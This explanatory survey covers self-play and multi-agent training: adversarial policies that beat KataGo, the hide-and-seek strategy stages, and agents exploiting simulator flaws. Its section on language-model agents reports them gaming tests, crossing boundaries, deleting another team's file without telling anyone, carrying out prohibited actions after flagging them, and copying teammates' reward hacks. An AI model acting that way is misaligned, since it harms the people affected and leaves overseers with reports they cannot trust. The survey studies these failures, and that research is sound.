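Go turned out to contain such a cycle. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. They trained an adversary network from random weights on games against frozen copies of KataGo. It faced early, weak versions first and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. During its search, the adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

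The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

They repeated the attack on the patched program, and the new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. (Go researchers call this the "cyclic" attack because of the ring's shape, not because of cycles among strategies.) The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. Against the original KataGo searching 4,096 lines of play per move, which is far beyond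 human strength, it won 97.3% of games. At 10 million lines per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats any human, and human amateurs beat the adversary, which is a very weak Go player. KataGo's weakness extends beyond one program and one sequence of moves. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, including one in which the bot had a nine-stone head start. People have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

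KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which the attack was under way. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary reliably. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the improved KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by testing later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training the defender against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved defender. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional neural network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional network processed the board too locally. They trained new adversaries to attack every defended program.

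| Program under attack | Lines of play searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo with hand-made positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with hand-made positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with hand-made positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

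All of these attacks used some form of the ring. Another adversary used an unrelated trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games. But KataGo was searching only 512 lines per move in those games.

The nine-round experiment is the most informative about self-play, because it resembles a small league with one exploiter. By the end, both sides could beat all their earlier opponents, so the contest had not gone in circles. The defender had learned to handle the rings it had met, but the adversary could still beat it just by changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to handle. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited how many the defender could encounter. Tseng and colleagues think that finding attacks with less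 computation, or using methods such as PSRO, might still produce a robust program.

Given the transformer result, the convolutional network is unlikely to have caused the weakness. Self-play is a plausible cause, because a program that trains against a copy of itself faces an opponent with the same weakness, and the copy never exploits it.

Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against the spinning-top picture, in which strong players should rarely be involved in cycles. It refutes the simplest version, where every strategy at one level beats every strategy below it. Czarnecki and colleagues also have a looser version, which requires only that each level as a whole does at least as well as the levels below when both choose their best mixtures of strategies. Under that version, a single weak strategy can still beat a single strong one. But the result weakens their practical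 advice in either case, because they expected a strong learner to need variety mainly among opponents near its own level, and the strategy that beat KataGo was far below it.

### What average strength hides

An Elo rating reduces a player to one number. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even match between any two of them. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) found a similar failure among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo, which relied on its estimates of who was winning, beat another, which relied on its move probabilities, in 70% of games. The second version always beat an older program called Zen, but Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. Adding a small cyclic term to the ratings corrected both predictions.

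A rating also depends on who is in the pool. Adding many copies of an opponent that a program beats can raise the program's rating even though the program has not changed. KataGo's rating was high because its usual opponents, human and artificial, did not try to capture rings. Professionals and enthusiasts had practised against it and analysed games with it for about three years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

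Exploitability is the better measure of the worst case, but nobody can calculate it in a game as large as Go. Training an adversary gives only a lower bound, which depends heavily on the adversary. Against the version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds of defence, one newly trained attacker got stuck at a 4% win rate when KataGo searched 4,096 lines per move. The final adversary from the nine rounds won 42% of its games even when KataGo searched sixteen times as many lines.

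## Hide-and-seek: six strategies from one simple reward

The rules of Go fix the board and the legal moves, so self-play can only find better ways to use them. Researchers at OpenAI wanted to see what competition would produce in a world of movable objects, where each team can rearrange the other's surroundings. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek, and six strategies and counter-strategies appeared one after another. In Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, Joel Leibo, who had helped coin the term "autocurriculum" earlier that year, called the game a robust example of an autocurriculum.

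### The game

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated square arena, with walls and rooms that change from game to game. The arena contains two movable ramps and three to nine boxes, some long enough to serve as wall panels. An agent moves by applying a force to itself. It can grab and drag an object in front of it, or lock the object in place so that only its own team can unlock it. It sees only what is in front of it and in its line of sight, but its distance sensors work in every direction.

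A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96 steps (40%), the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. If the hiders all stay out of sight for those 144 steps, they each score 144. If a seeker can see at least one of them for 44 of the steps, they each score 100 − 44 = 56. Each hider has a reason to protect the others because they all lose a point whenever one is seen. The only other part of the reward is a penalty for going too far outside the play area, so agents get nothing for touching a box or climbing a ramp.

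All the agents, both hiders and seekers, shared one policy, but each acted on its own observations and memory of the game. When Baker and colleagues gave the agents separate policies, all six stages still appeared but took more games. They trained the agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. A second network, the value function, estimated each agent's expected return from the full state of the arena, including what the agent could not see. This gave the agents no unfair advantage, because the value function is used only in training and does not choose actions.

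### The six stages

The game counts below are approximate. The last comes from Quanta Magazine, and the others from Baker and colleagues.

| Stage | Games played so far | Team that changed | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From the start | Both | Hiders flee and seekers pursue |
| Fort building | 25 million | Hiders | Move boxes together and lock them |
| Ramp use | 100 million | Seekers | Push a ramp to the fort and climb in |
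| Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders | Put the ramps out of reach and lock them |
| Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers | Ride on top of a box to the fort |
| Surf defence | 458 million | Hiders | Lock every box before building |

Running away works badly for the hiders because the arena is small and a seeker only has to keep one of them in view. After about 25 million games, they start using the preparation phase to barricade doorways or to build shelters by pushing boxes against each other and the walls. They lock the boxes so that the seekers cannot pull the shelter apart. Time is short, so they divide the work, each fetching its own box.

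When the hiders seal their fort, the seekers lose a point at every step whatever they do, so a policy gradient has no action to reinforce over another. The seekers presumably escape this only because the games vary. Some forts have gaps, and occasionally a ramp is already against a wall when a seeker runs into it. Learning to use ramps takes another 75 million games, three times as long as the hiders needed to discover forts. By then, seekers push a ramp up to the shelter, climb it and jump in.

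Within 10 million games, the hiders learn to keep the ramps from the seekers. They either lock the ramps at the edge of the play area before shutting themselves in, or pull them inside the fort. They probably learn this quickly because they already know how to move and lock other objects.

No new strategy appeared for the next 270 million games, more than twice as many as in all the training up to that point. Then the seekers learned to use the ramps that the hiders had locked in place, which they could still climb. A seeker brings a box to a locked ramp, walks up the ramp, steps onto the box and rides it across the arena to the fort, where the seeker can look down over the wall.

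A real person could not move a box by standing on it and pulling, because their feet would push back on it just as hard. In the simulator, an agent's movement action applies a force to its body whether or not it is touching the ground, so an agent holding the box beneath it moves the box too. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes during the preparation phase, before building the shelter, so that the seekers had nothing to ride.

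The stages build on one another more than the hunting strategies described earlier do. Hiders that lock the boxes still build forts and still have to deal with the ramps, so each defence adds a step to the one before.

As in other self-play, the score alone would not have revealed this progress, so the researchers also tracked how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many were locked, both during the preparation phase and over the whole game. When the hiders learned to build forts, for example, they moved and locked many more boxes before the seekers were released. Choosing such measurements requires some idea of what to look for, and OpenAI wrote that it expected good ones to become harder to design as environments grew.

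### What the designers expected

The designers had supplied the boxes, ramps and locks. The first four stages did not surprise them, and they believed ramp defence would be the last stage. Bowen Baker told Inverse, a news site, that box surfing was probably the biggest surprise. OpenAI wrote that it "did not know our environment supported" some of the strategies.

The environment's designers did not foresee box surfing, although they could have worked it out from the movement code by asking what happens when an agent grabs the box it is standing on. They had no particular reason to ask, whereas the seekers tried an enormous number of actions in a situation where almost nothing else worked. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) classifies surfing as the exploitation of a simulator bug, along with other physics exploits that the same agents found.

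The long gap before surfing matters at least as much as the surfing itself, because it shows that a long plateau in this kind of training is weak evidence that the agents have found every strategy. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers suspected after ramp defence that no new strategies would emerge. If they had stopped at 300 million games, they would have had almost 200 million games without a new strategy to support that mistaken view.

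Baker and colleagues also tried variants of the game. In one, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders trapped the seekers. Walling in a few seekers can take fewer boxes than walling off a large area, and it protects all the food at once.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the range of strategies in hide-and-seek is bounded and that the game, as it stands, will probably not produce more than these six. There are only two kinds of movable object, and once the hiders have locked all the boxes and dealt with the ramps, the seekers have little left to use. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) uses a smaller version, with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp, that has only four stages. The objects and physics limited how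 many problems the agents met, and competition determined the order. Hide-and-seek therefore could not have confirmed Baker and colleagues' conjecture that self-play in richer worlds could lead to open-ended growth in complexity.

### What the sequence depended on

In tests of the effect of scale, agents in the default set-up needed 132.3 million games (31.7 billion steps) and 34 hours of training to reach ramp defence. The policy had only about 1.6 million parameters, so most of the effort went into playing games.

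The batch size, the amount of experience used for each update, was critical. Baker and colleagues measured it in chunks of ten steps. From 32,000 chunks up to the largest size they tried, bigger batches greatly reduced the training time but barely changed the number of games needed. With 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, the agents never reached ramp defence in the games allowed. One likely reason is that the most important successes are rare at first. When only a few games in a thousand include a lucky climb into a fort, a small batch may contain one or none, and random variation in the other games can easily outweigh its effect on the policy.

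The curriculum depended on both competition and the variation that the designers had programmed into the environment. In the main experiment, the size of the teams, the number and shape of the boxes, the starting positions and the walls all changed from game to game. As the researchers removed these sources of variation, fewer stages appeared, and in the most restricted setting there were only two. Agents also sometimes settled on cruder strategies, such as hiders running away while holding a box between themselves and the seekers. With a fixed layout, agents can do well with one memorised routine, and seekers less often encounter the chance arrangements that might show them what a ramp is for.

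Progress also depended on the all-seeing value function. A hider sitting in a closed fort cannot see a seeker pushing a ramp towards the wall outside. A value function limited to the hider's view would predict a good result until the seeker dropped in, and the sudden loss would then count against whatever the hider had just been doing, such as standing still. A value function that takes the ramp's position as input lowers its prediction as soon as the danger appears, which helps to separate the hider's mistakes from events it could not control at the time.

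Some seemingly minor design choices had large effects that would have been hard to predict from a description of the game. Agents needed far more games when each had its own locks, which its teammates could not open. The number of games needed also depended on the minimum number of long boxes in the arena.

Baker and colleagues used only three random seeds, too few to show how often a run would stop before box surfing. OpenAI says that "as many as six" strategies emerge. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, repeated the experiment with the same settings on their own training system and reproduced the sequence as far as ramp defence, up to five times faster than OpenAI had. One of them, Yi Wu, had also worked on the original. They could not get any of the open-source systems they tried to handle training on this scale. When they doubled the size of the playground without lengthening the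 games, the agents still learned to lock the ramps, though training took almost twice as long on the same hardware. This is good evidence that the early stages are repeatable. Mei and colleagues describe only the first four stages, so their work does not show whether box surfing, which the designers had failed to predict, is repeatable too.

Computation is now a much smaller obstacle. In *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the hide-and-seek environment to run at more than 1.9 million steps per second on a single graphics processor. At that speed, simulating 458 million games of 240 steps would take about 16 hours, although training the agents would take additional computation. Prior knowledge can shorten the process far more. In *AgentGarten* (2026), agents based on a pretrained model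 were building shelters and using ramps within ten rounds of play.

### Comparison with curiosity

Competition and intrinsic motivation can both get agents to explore without giving them specific tasks. Intrinsic motivation, often called curiosity, rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. Baker and colleagues compared hide-and-seek with count-based exploration, in which the agent counts its visits to each state and earns a bonus for reaching rarely visited ones. The bonus is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so a bonus of 1 on the first visit falls to 0.1 on the hundredth.

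The result depends heavily on what counts as a state. In the simplest version, a state was the position of the boxes on the floor, so agents could earn a bonus only by moving boxes to new places. They moved the boxes, but without any apparent purpose. When the state included everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, meaningful interaction with the objects declined.

In a made-up example where the floor has 100 squares, two boxes can be arranged in about 10,000 ways. Giving each box four possible orientations raises the count to 160,000, and including the agent's position raises it to 16 million. Most of these states would not interest a human observer, but an agent that earns bonuses for reaching new states can keep collecting them for a very long time just by wandering about. A hider's reward instead depends on whether a seeker can see any hider, so only arrangements that affect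 visibility are worth learning.

OpenAI concluded that competition would be the better way to produce human-relevant skills as environments grew. The comparison supports competition over these particular forms of curiosity, but the setup somewhat favoured competition. People already know hide-and-seek, and the researchers had put objects suited to building and climbing in the arena, so behaviour that succeeded in the game was likely to look sensible. A competitive game with a less familiar objective might produce equally complex behaviour that nobody could interpret.

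### Five tests of transfer

Baker and colleagues designed five new tasks to test whether an agent that builds a fort understands something general about objects or has only learned a routine that works in hide-and-seek. On each task, they trained agents that had previously learned hide-and-seek, agents that had been trained with count-based exploration, and agents that started from random weights.

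| Task | What the agent has to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch objects disappear to the left or right and remember how many went each way | Slightly worse than count-based training |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which to lock several boxes | Slightly better than both alternatives |
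| Construction from a blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as random weights, but slightly slower to learn |

Hide-and-seek training helped on three of the five tasks, and only modestly. The most surprising result was on the shelter task, where the hide-and-seek agents learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents that had never seen a box. Anyone who had watched them play would probably have expected this to be their best task, because they had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games.

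OpenAI attributes this to the agents' skills being entangled with the situation in which they learned them. The agents could place boxes precisely when hiding from seekers, but they could not separate that ability from the rest of the game and apply it to a new goal with only a little further training. Baker and colleagues suspect that the gains on the other tasks came from reusing ways of representing objects, which is easier than reusing whole skills. The tests cannot settle this, because they measured how quickly each agent learned and how well it finally did, and either explanation could account for those scores.

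Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist then at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to reproduce the ability of humans and other higher animals to handle new situations. The transfer results fit the first description much better. Igor Mordatch, a researcher on the project, agreed that although the agents' behaviour looked humanlike, it was unclear whether their knowledge was organised in a humanlike way. OpenAI expected skills to transfer more easily if agents learned them in more varied environments, where they had to use the same skill for many purposes.

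## Exploiting flaws in the environment

The skills that agents learned in hide-and-seek worked mainly in their simulator, and some depended on its flaws. Box surfing is the best-known example, but the agents found at least three others. Researchers call such behaviour specification gaming or reward hacking, which Dharna and colleagues define as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Sometimes the reward itself is wrong, but in other cases, including most of those in hide-and-seek, the reward is reasonable and the environment allows something its designers thought impossible.

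### Endless running and misused ramps

Early versions of the arena had no boundary. Hiders learned to grab a box and run backwards with it for the whole game, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. They had a head start of 96 steps and never had to stop or turn. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way, while Packt Hub, a technology news site, reports that they rarely learned to do it. Both may be true, since hiders could have rarely discovered the strategy but always won once they used it.

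The designers put walls around the play area and, according to Baker and colleagues, gave a reward of −10 to any agent that left an 18-metre square. A hidden hider earns +1 per step, so one step outside cancels the reward from ten steps of hiding. Dharna and colleagues presume that the penalty was a backup in case the agents found a way past the walls.

The hiders learned to push ramps through the arena's walls, out of the seekers' reach, by shoving them into a corner at the right angle. Physics simulators typically move objects in small time steps and push them apart when they overlap, so an object under enough pressure can end up on the wrong side of a barrier, which is presumably what happened here. Removing the ramps was a better defence than locking them, because seekers can still climb a locked ramp to start surfing. It also drew no penalty, because the penalty for leaving the arena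 applied only to agents, not to objects. Dharna and colleagues mention no patch for this exploit. One possible fix would be to return any object that leaves the arena.

Seekers had their own ramp exploit. Tech Monitor, another news site, reports that they learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. This probably helped for the same reason as climbing, because a seeker that is high enough can see or drop into a fort. Neither news site mentions a patch. The hiders' habit of locking ramps far from the fort would have made the trick less useful, but the simulator would still have allowed it.

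### Is box surfing a bug?

A ramp passing through a wall is clearly a bug, because the designers meant the wall to be solid. Box surfing is harder to classify, because nothing malfunctioned when the seekers combined two permitted actions, moving and holding a box. Baker and colleagues count it among their six strategies but also list it among the "small inaccuracies" that the agents exploited.

One view is that anything the code permits is legal, which is how people treat Go. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move called a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn to use it only on the third or fourth line, and some thought the operator had made a mistake. But nobody could call the move a bug, because the rules of Go fully define what a player may do, and the game does not have to match anything outside itself.

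A physics simulator usually has to match the system it simulates. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the video game Doom inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting, and it could put out fireballs as they formed. It scored well in the imitation, but a policy of this kind fails in the real game. A policy that relies on box surfing would also fail in a robot.

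Whether surfing counts as a bug depends on what the simulator is for. It is a bug if the simulator is meant to teach agents skills for the physical world. But if the aim is to find out whether competition leads agents to new strategies, surfing is at least as good evidence as ramp use, because the designers supplied the ramps for climbing but did not plan for surfing. Baker and colleagues had both aims, which is probably why they describe surfing in both ways.

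### Why training finds flaws

A policy gradient reinforces actions according to the return they lead to, so it reinforces exploiting a glitch as strongly as carrying out a clever plan with the same return.

Designers tend to leave out rules that a person would follow without being told. In one project that Dharna and colleagues describe, researchers trained a network to control the magnetic coils of an experimental fusion reactor. The network kept the plasma stable partly by using coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Nobody had thought to forbid this because no engineer would have tried it. The physicists were impressed but asked the team never to do it again, and the team removed those coils from the network's control.

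Agents also try far more things during training than a human tester could. If seekers successfully rode a box by chance in one game in a million, a person checking the simulator would almost certainly never see it. But it would happen about 270 times in the 270 million games between ramp defence and box surfing.

### What a rival adds

The simulator allowed those lucky rides from the start, but the hiders' defence made them worth exploiting. Training reinforces a ride only if it scores higher than the seekers would otherwise expect. Suppose that a ride lets a seeker keep a hider in view for the last 100 of the 144 scoring steps, for a score of 100 − 44 = 56. If seekers can already expect 56 by climbing a ramp, the ride has an advantage of zero and training does not reinforce it. Once the hiders have locked the ramps and sealed their fort, the seekers can expect only −144, so the same ride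 has an advantage of 56 − (−144) = 200.

A rival can also block an exploit, as the hiders did by locking the boxes, but only if it has a countermove and enough time to use it. Baker and colleagues found that the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had discovered this defence, probably because teams of one or two often could not lock every box before the seekers' release. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Seekers had no countermove when a hider ran away forever or a ramp disappeared through a wall.

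Competition also puts little pressure on a system to drop an exploit that does not hurt its rival. Casey Chu and colleagues used CycleGAN, a system that learns to translate between two kinds of image, to turn aerial photographs into maps and the maps back into photographs. A rival network was trained to tell the generated maps from real ones. CycleGAN learned to hide details of each photograph in its map as a pattern too faint for people to see. In one case, black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstructed photograph although that part of the map looked plain grey. The rival's only task was to spot fake maps, so it did little to discourage hidden information in convincing ones.

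### Exploits without competition

Agents trained without a rival also find flaws. Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected many examples from evolutionary algorithms in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that moved quickly, but got tall, rigid ones that fell over, because falling moves a tall body a long way sideways. In another, a six-legged robot turned upside down and travelled without using its feet.

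*AI Finds A Way*, a sequel by Dharna and colleagues, collects 26 anecdotes from across machine learning. In one, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players. In another experiment, researchers looking for new ways for a simulated humanoid to walk removed the rule that ended an attempt when it fell, and the humanoid fell over and slid along on its hips.

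These cases show that agents can exploit flaws without competition, but competition can affect when they do. From the start of training, circling in the lagoon scored higher than racing because of where the game's designers had put the targets. Box surfing became worth learning only after the hiders had blocked the easier ways in. A rival can therefore expose a flaw late in training, after the environment has seemed sound for hundreds of millions of games.

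Neither collection can show whether competition makes exploits more common, because people contribute surprising stories and rarely report runs in which nothing odd happened. A better test would be to freeze the hiders once they have learned ramp defence and keep training the seekers. If surfing appeared as soon as it does against hiders that keep learning, a difficult but fixed opponent would be enough to produce it.

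A more effective search can also uncover rare flaws when an agent has no rival. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent on NetHack, a game about exploring a dungeon full of monsters, and gave it extra rewards based on a language model's judgement of what looked like progress. The agent's task was to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down, and it achieved an unprecedented 40% success rate without ever leaving the first level. It ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations and waited until a nearby monster took on the Oracle's appearance, which the reward program counted as success. Agents trained with earlier methods had not found this trick.

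### How often language-model agents cheat

Language models have learned a great deal about what people mean by their instructions, but this often does not stop them from exploiting loopholes. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table gives results for eight of the 20 models, and some of the results come from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

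| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The estimates are too imprecise for small differences between models to mean much. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan's definition is also broad, covering both tampering with the scoring program and crossing boundaries that an agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion.

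The true rates may be higher wherever detection is imperfect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations and treats the results as lower bounds for this reason. Some of the cheating it catches is open. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in security exercises and then carried them out anyway.

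None of this is evidence about multi-agent training, because Gray Swan tested finished models and did not vary their training. Cheating rates differed widely between two models from the same company, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the models differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

However, contact between agents after training can make cheating more common. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any of their teammates' work. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest.

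### Patching an unknown list of flaws

Patching works best when it removes the cause of an exploit. If agents in hide-and-seek could propel themselves only while standing on the ground or a fixed object, they could no longer surf on boxes, and any other trick that relied on the same mistake would fail too. A penalty for standing on a moving box would stop only surfing. Such a penalty resembles KataGo's training on known ring attacks, which left it vulnerable to slightly different rings.

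Removing one exploit can also make others more attractive, just as a rival's defence can. Researchers training teams of agents on StarCraft II battles first rewarded them for damaging the enemy. Some enemy units have shields that recover, and the agents let the shields recover so that they could damage them again. In experiments without this reward, the agents moved their units outside the area where they could control them, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. The researchers had to change the boundary as well.

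Patching an environment does not by itself change a policy that has already learned to cheat there. Faisal reports that in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Rejecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading either. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

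Tests for cheating can also have flaws. Claus Wilke and colleagues tried to stop self-copying computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster by testing each mutant in isolation and discarding any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves during the test, so their copying rates outside it still rose.

The hardest problem is knowing how many flaws remain, since even a long period without new exploits, like the one before box surfing, is weak evidence that none are left. One approach is to plant some flaws. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable loopholes to computer tasks so that a program can record when an agent uses one. It also varies how much the instructions reveal about the loopholes, to test whether a warning can prevent exploits that it does not describe.

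Planted flaws could also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. If agents find 10 of 20 planted flaws and 3 real ones, a first guess would be that they have also found half of the real flaws and about 3 remain. That guess assumes planted flaws are as easy to find as real ones. It is likely to be too low if the real flaws include ones like box surfing, which are hard to find and which nobody would have thought to plant.

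## Teams, populations and mixed motives

Shared rewards, like those of the hiders in hide-and-seek, make cooperation worthwhile, but they also make it harder for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped.

### Credit assignment in teams

Suppose that in every game each member of a team either adds a point to the team's score or subtracts one, and that everyone receives the total as a reward. A player's reward then combines the effect of its own choice with the effects of its teammates' choices, which are noise for its own learning. Ten teammates add ten times as much noise (measured as variance) as one does, so the player needs about ten times as many games to measure its own effect equally well. The same difficulty arises when several language models work on parts of one task.

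Individual rewards avoid this problem but can discourage teamwork. A footballer who is paid only for their own goals has no reason to pass. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) describes a further drawback of shared rewards. If one player becomes competent first, its teammate's experiments tend to get in the way and lower the shared reward. Training then discourages those experiments, and the weaker player may never learn to contribute.

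### Capture the Flag

One solution is to let the rewards evolve. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to take each other's flag and carry it home, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their base. The agents received only the pixels on their own screens and the game's points, and each game used a new, randomly generated map.

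A game lasts five minutes, and each player takes 4,500 actions. Agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave each agent an internal reward with 13 weights, one for each kind of event that earns points, such as picking up a flag. Reinforcement learning adjusted the policy to earn more of this internal reward, while a slower evolutionary process adjusted the weights to win more games. Thirty agents trained together, as teammates and as opponents, usually with others of similar skill. When an agent fell far enough behind another, it copied the stronger agent's policy and weights, and each copied weight then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%.

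Early in training, the agents' reward weights strongly favoured picking up the opponents' flag. That weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled. Midway through training, the agents very often followed a teammate around, but they later mostly stopped. They defended their home base more often towards the end.

The researchers ran tournaments with 40 people experienced in such games. On average, a pair of agents captured 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. The only humans to beat two agents had an agent as their own teammate, and even then their chance of winning was 5%. The agents hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for humans, and reacted in about half the time. But the agents still won more often than humans when the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to a human level.

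Two professional games testers did better. After six hours of practice on a single fixed map, they could consistently beat the agents by charting their preferred routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time. As with KataGo, agents that were on average much stronger than people had habits that a determined opponent could exploit, although changing the map made this much harder.

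An experienced player would have expected most of the agents' tactics, such as waiting in the enemy base for the flag to return. Their ability to play alongside people they had never met was less predictable, and most likely came from training with varied teammates. Agents trained by ordinary self-play with the game's standard points stopped improving below the level of strong human players. However, the full system also had evolved rewards and a different network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the population.

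### Passing in simulated soccer

Liu and colleagues used a similar method for two-a-side soccer, with 32 agents whose bodies were spheres with two arms. Four agents, chosen at random, played in each match. Agents earned rewards for scoring, moving towards the ball and moving it towards the opponents' goal, and lost reward for conceding, but there was no specific reward for passing.

Evolution adjusted the weight of each reward and its discount factor, which sets how much a delayed reward counts. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a goal 100 steps away (five seconds) counts for 37% of its value, and with 0.999 it counts for 90%. The discount factor for goals rose during training, so the agents gave more weight to distant goals, and the reward for chasing the ball became less important.

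At first, both members of a team crowded around the ball. Later they spread out, and passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, although the total number of passes barely changed. A long pass can earn a reward without any teamwork, because kicking the ball upfield usually moves it towards the goal. Better evidence of teamwork comes from a test in which a player had the ball, with two opponents in front and a teammate to one side. After 5 billion steps of training, the player completed 0 passes in 100 trials with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. After 80 billion steps, it completed 76 and 56 respectively. Liu and colleagues also fed the policy false positions for the other players, and found that changing the teammate's position affected its actions more than changing either opponent's.

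Passing was unsurprising, since the researchers had built the game to look for cooperation and passing is a familiar part of football. Competition and cooperation probably both contributed to it. Opponents make it harder to dribble alone, and teammates share the result, so a player has a reason to pass and let someone else score.

Competition can produce individual ball skills without teammates. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes a humanoid that learned soccer by playing recent versions of itself for 140 simulated years, with scoring as its only objective. The robotics company reports that dribbling past a defender, shielding the ball and tackling all emerged without separate rewards, and that the policy then worked in a physical robot. These are standard soccer skills, so the achievement is in learning them and transferring them to hardware. Skild presents the method as further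 training for its base model, S1, which had already learned from human videos and demonstrations. The company published footage but no match statistics, and it has left larger teams for its next release.

### Growth and scarcity

*Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) lets the number of agents in an environment change between episodes, whereas soccer and Capture the Flag have a fixed number of players per match. Its agents belong to "species", each with one shared policy, and live on many copies of the same environment, called islands. If a species earns high rewards on an island, more of its members go there in later episodes. The total number of agents stays the same to limit computation, so growth on one island means decline elsewhere. A strategy that works well on an uncrowded island may stop working as its success brings more agents there.

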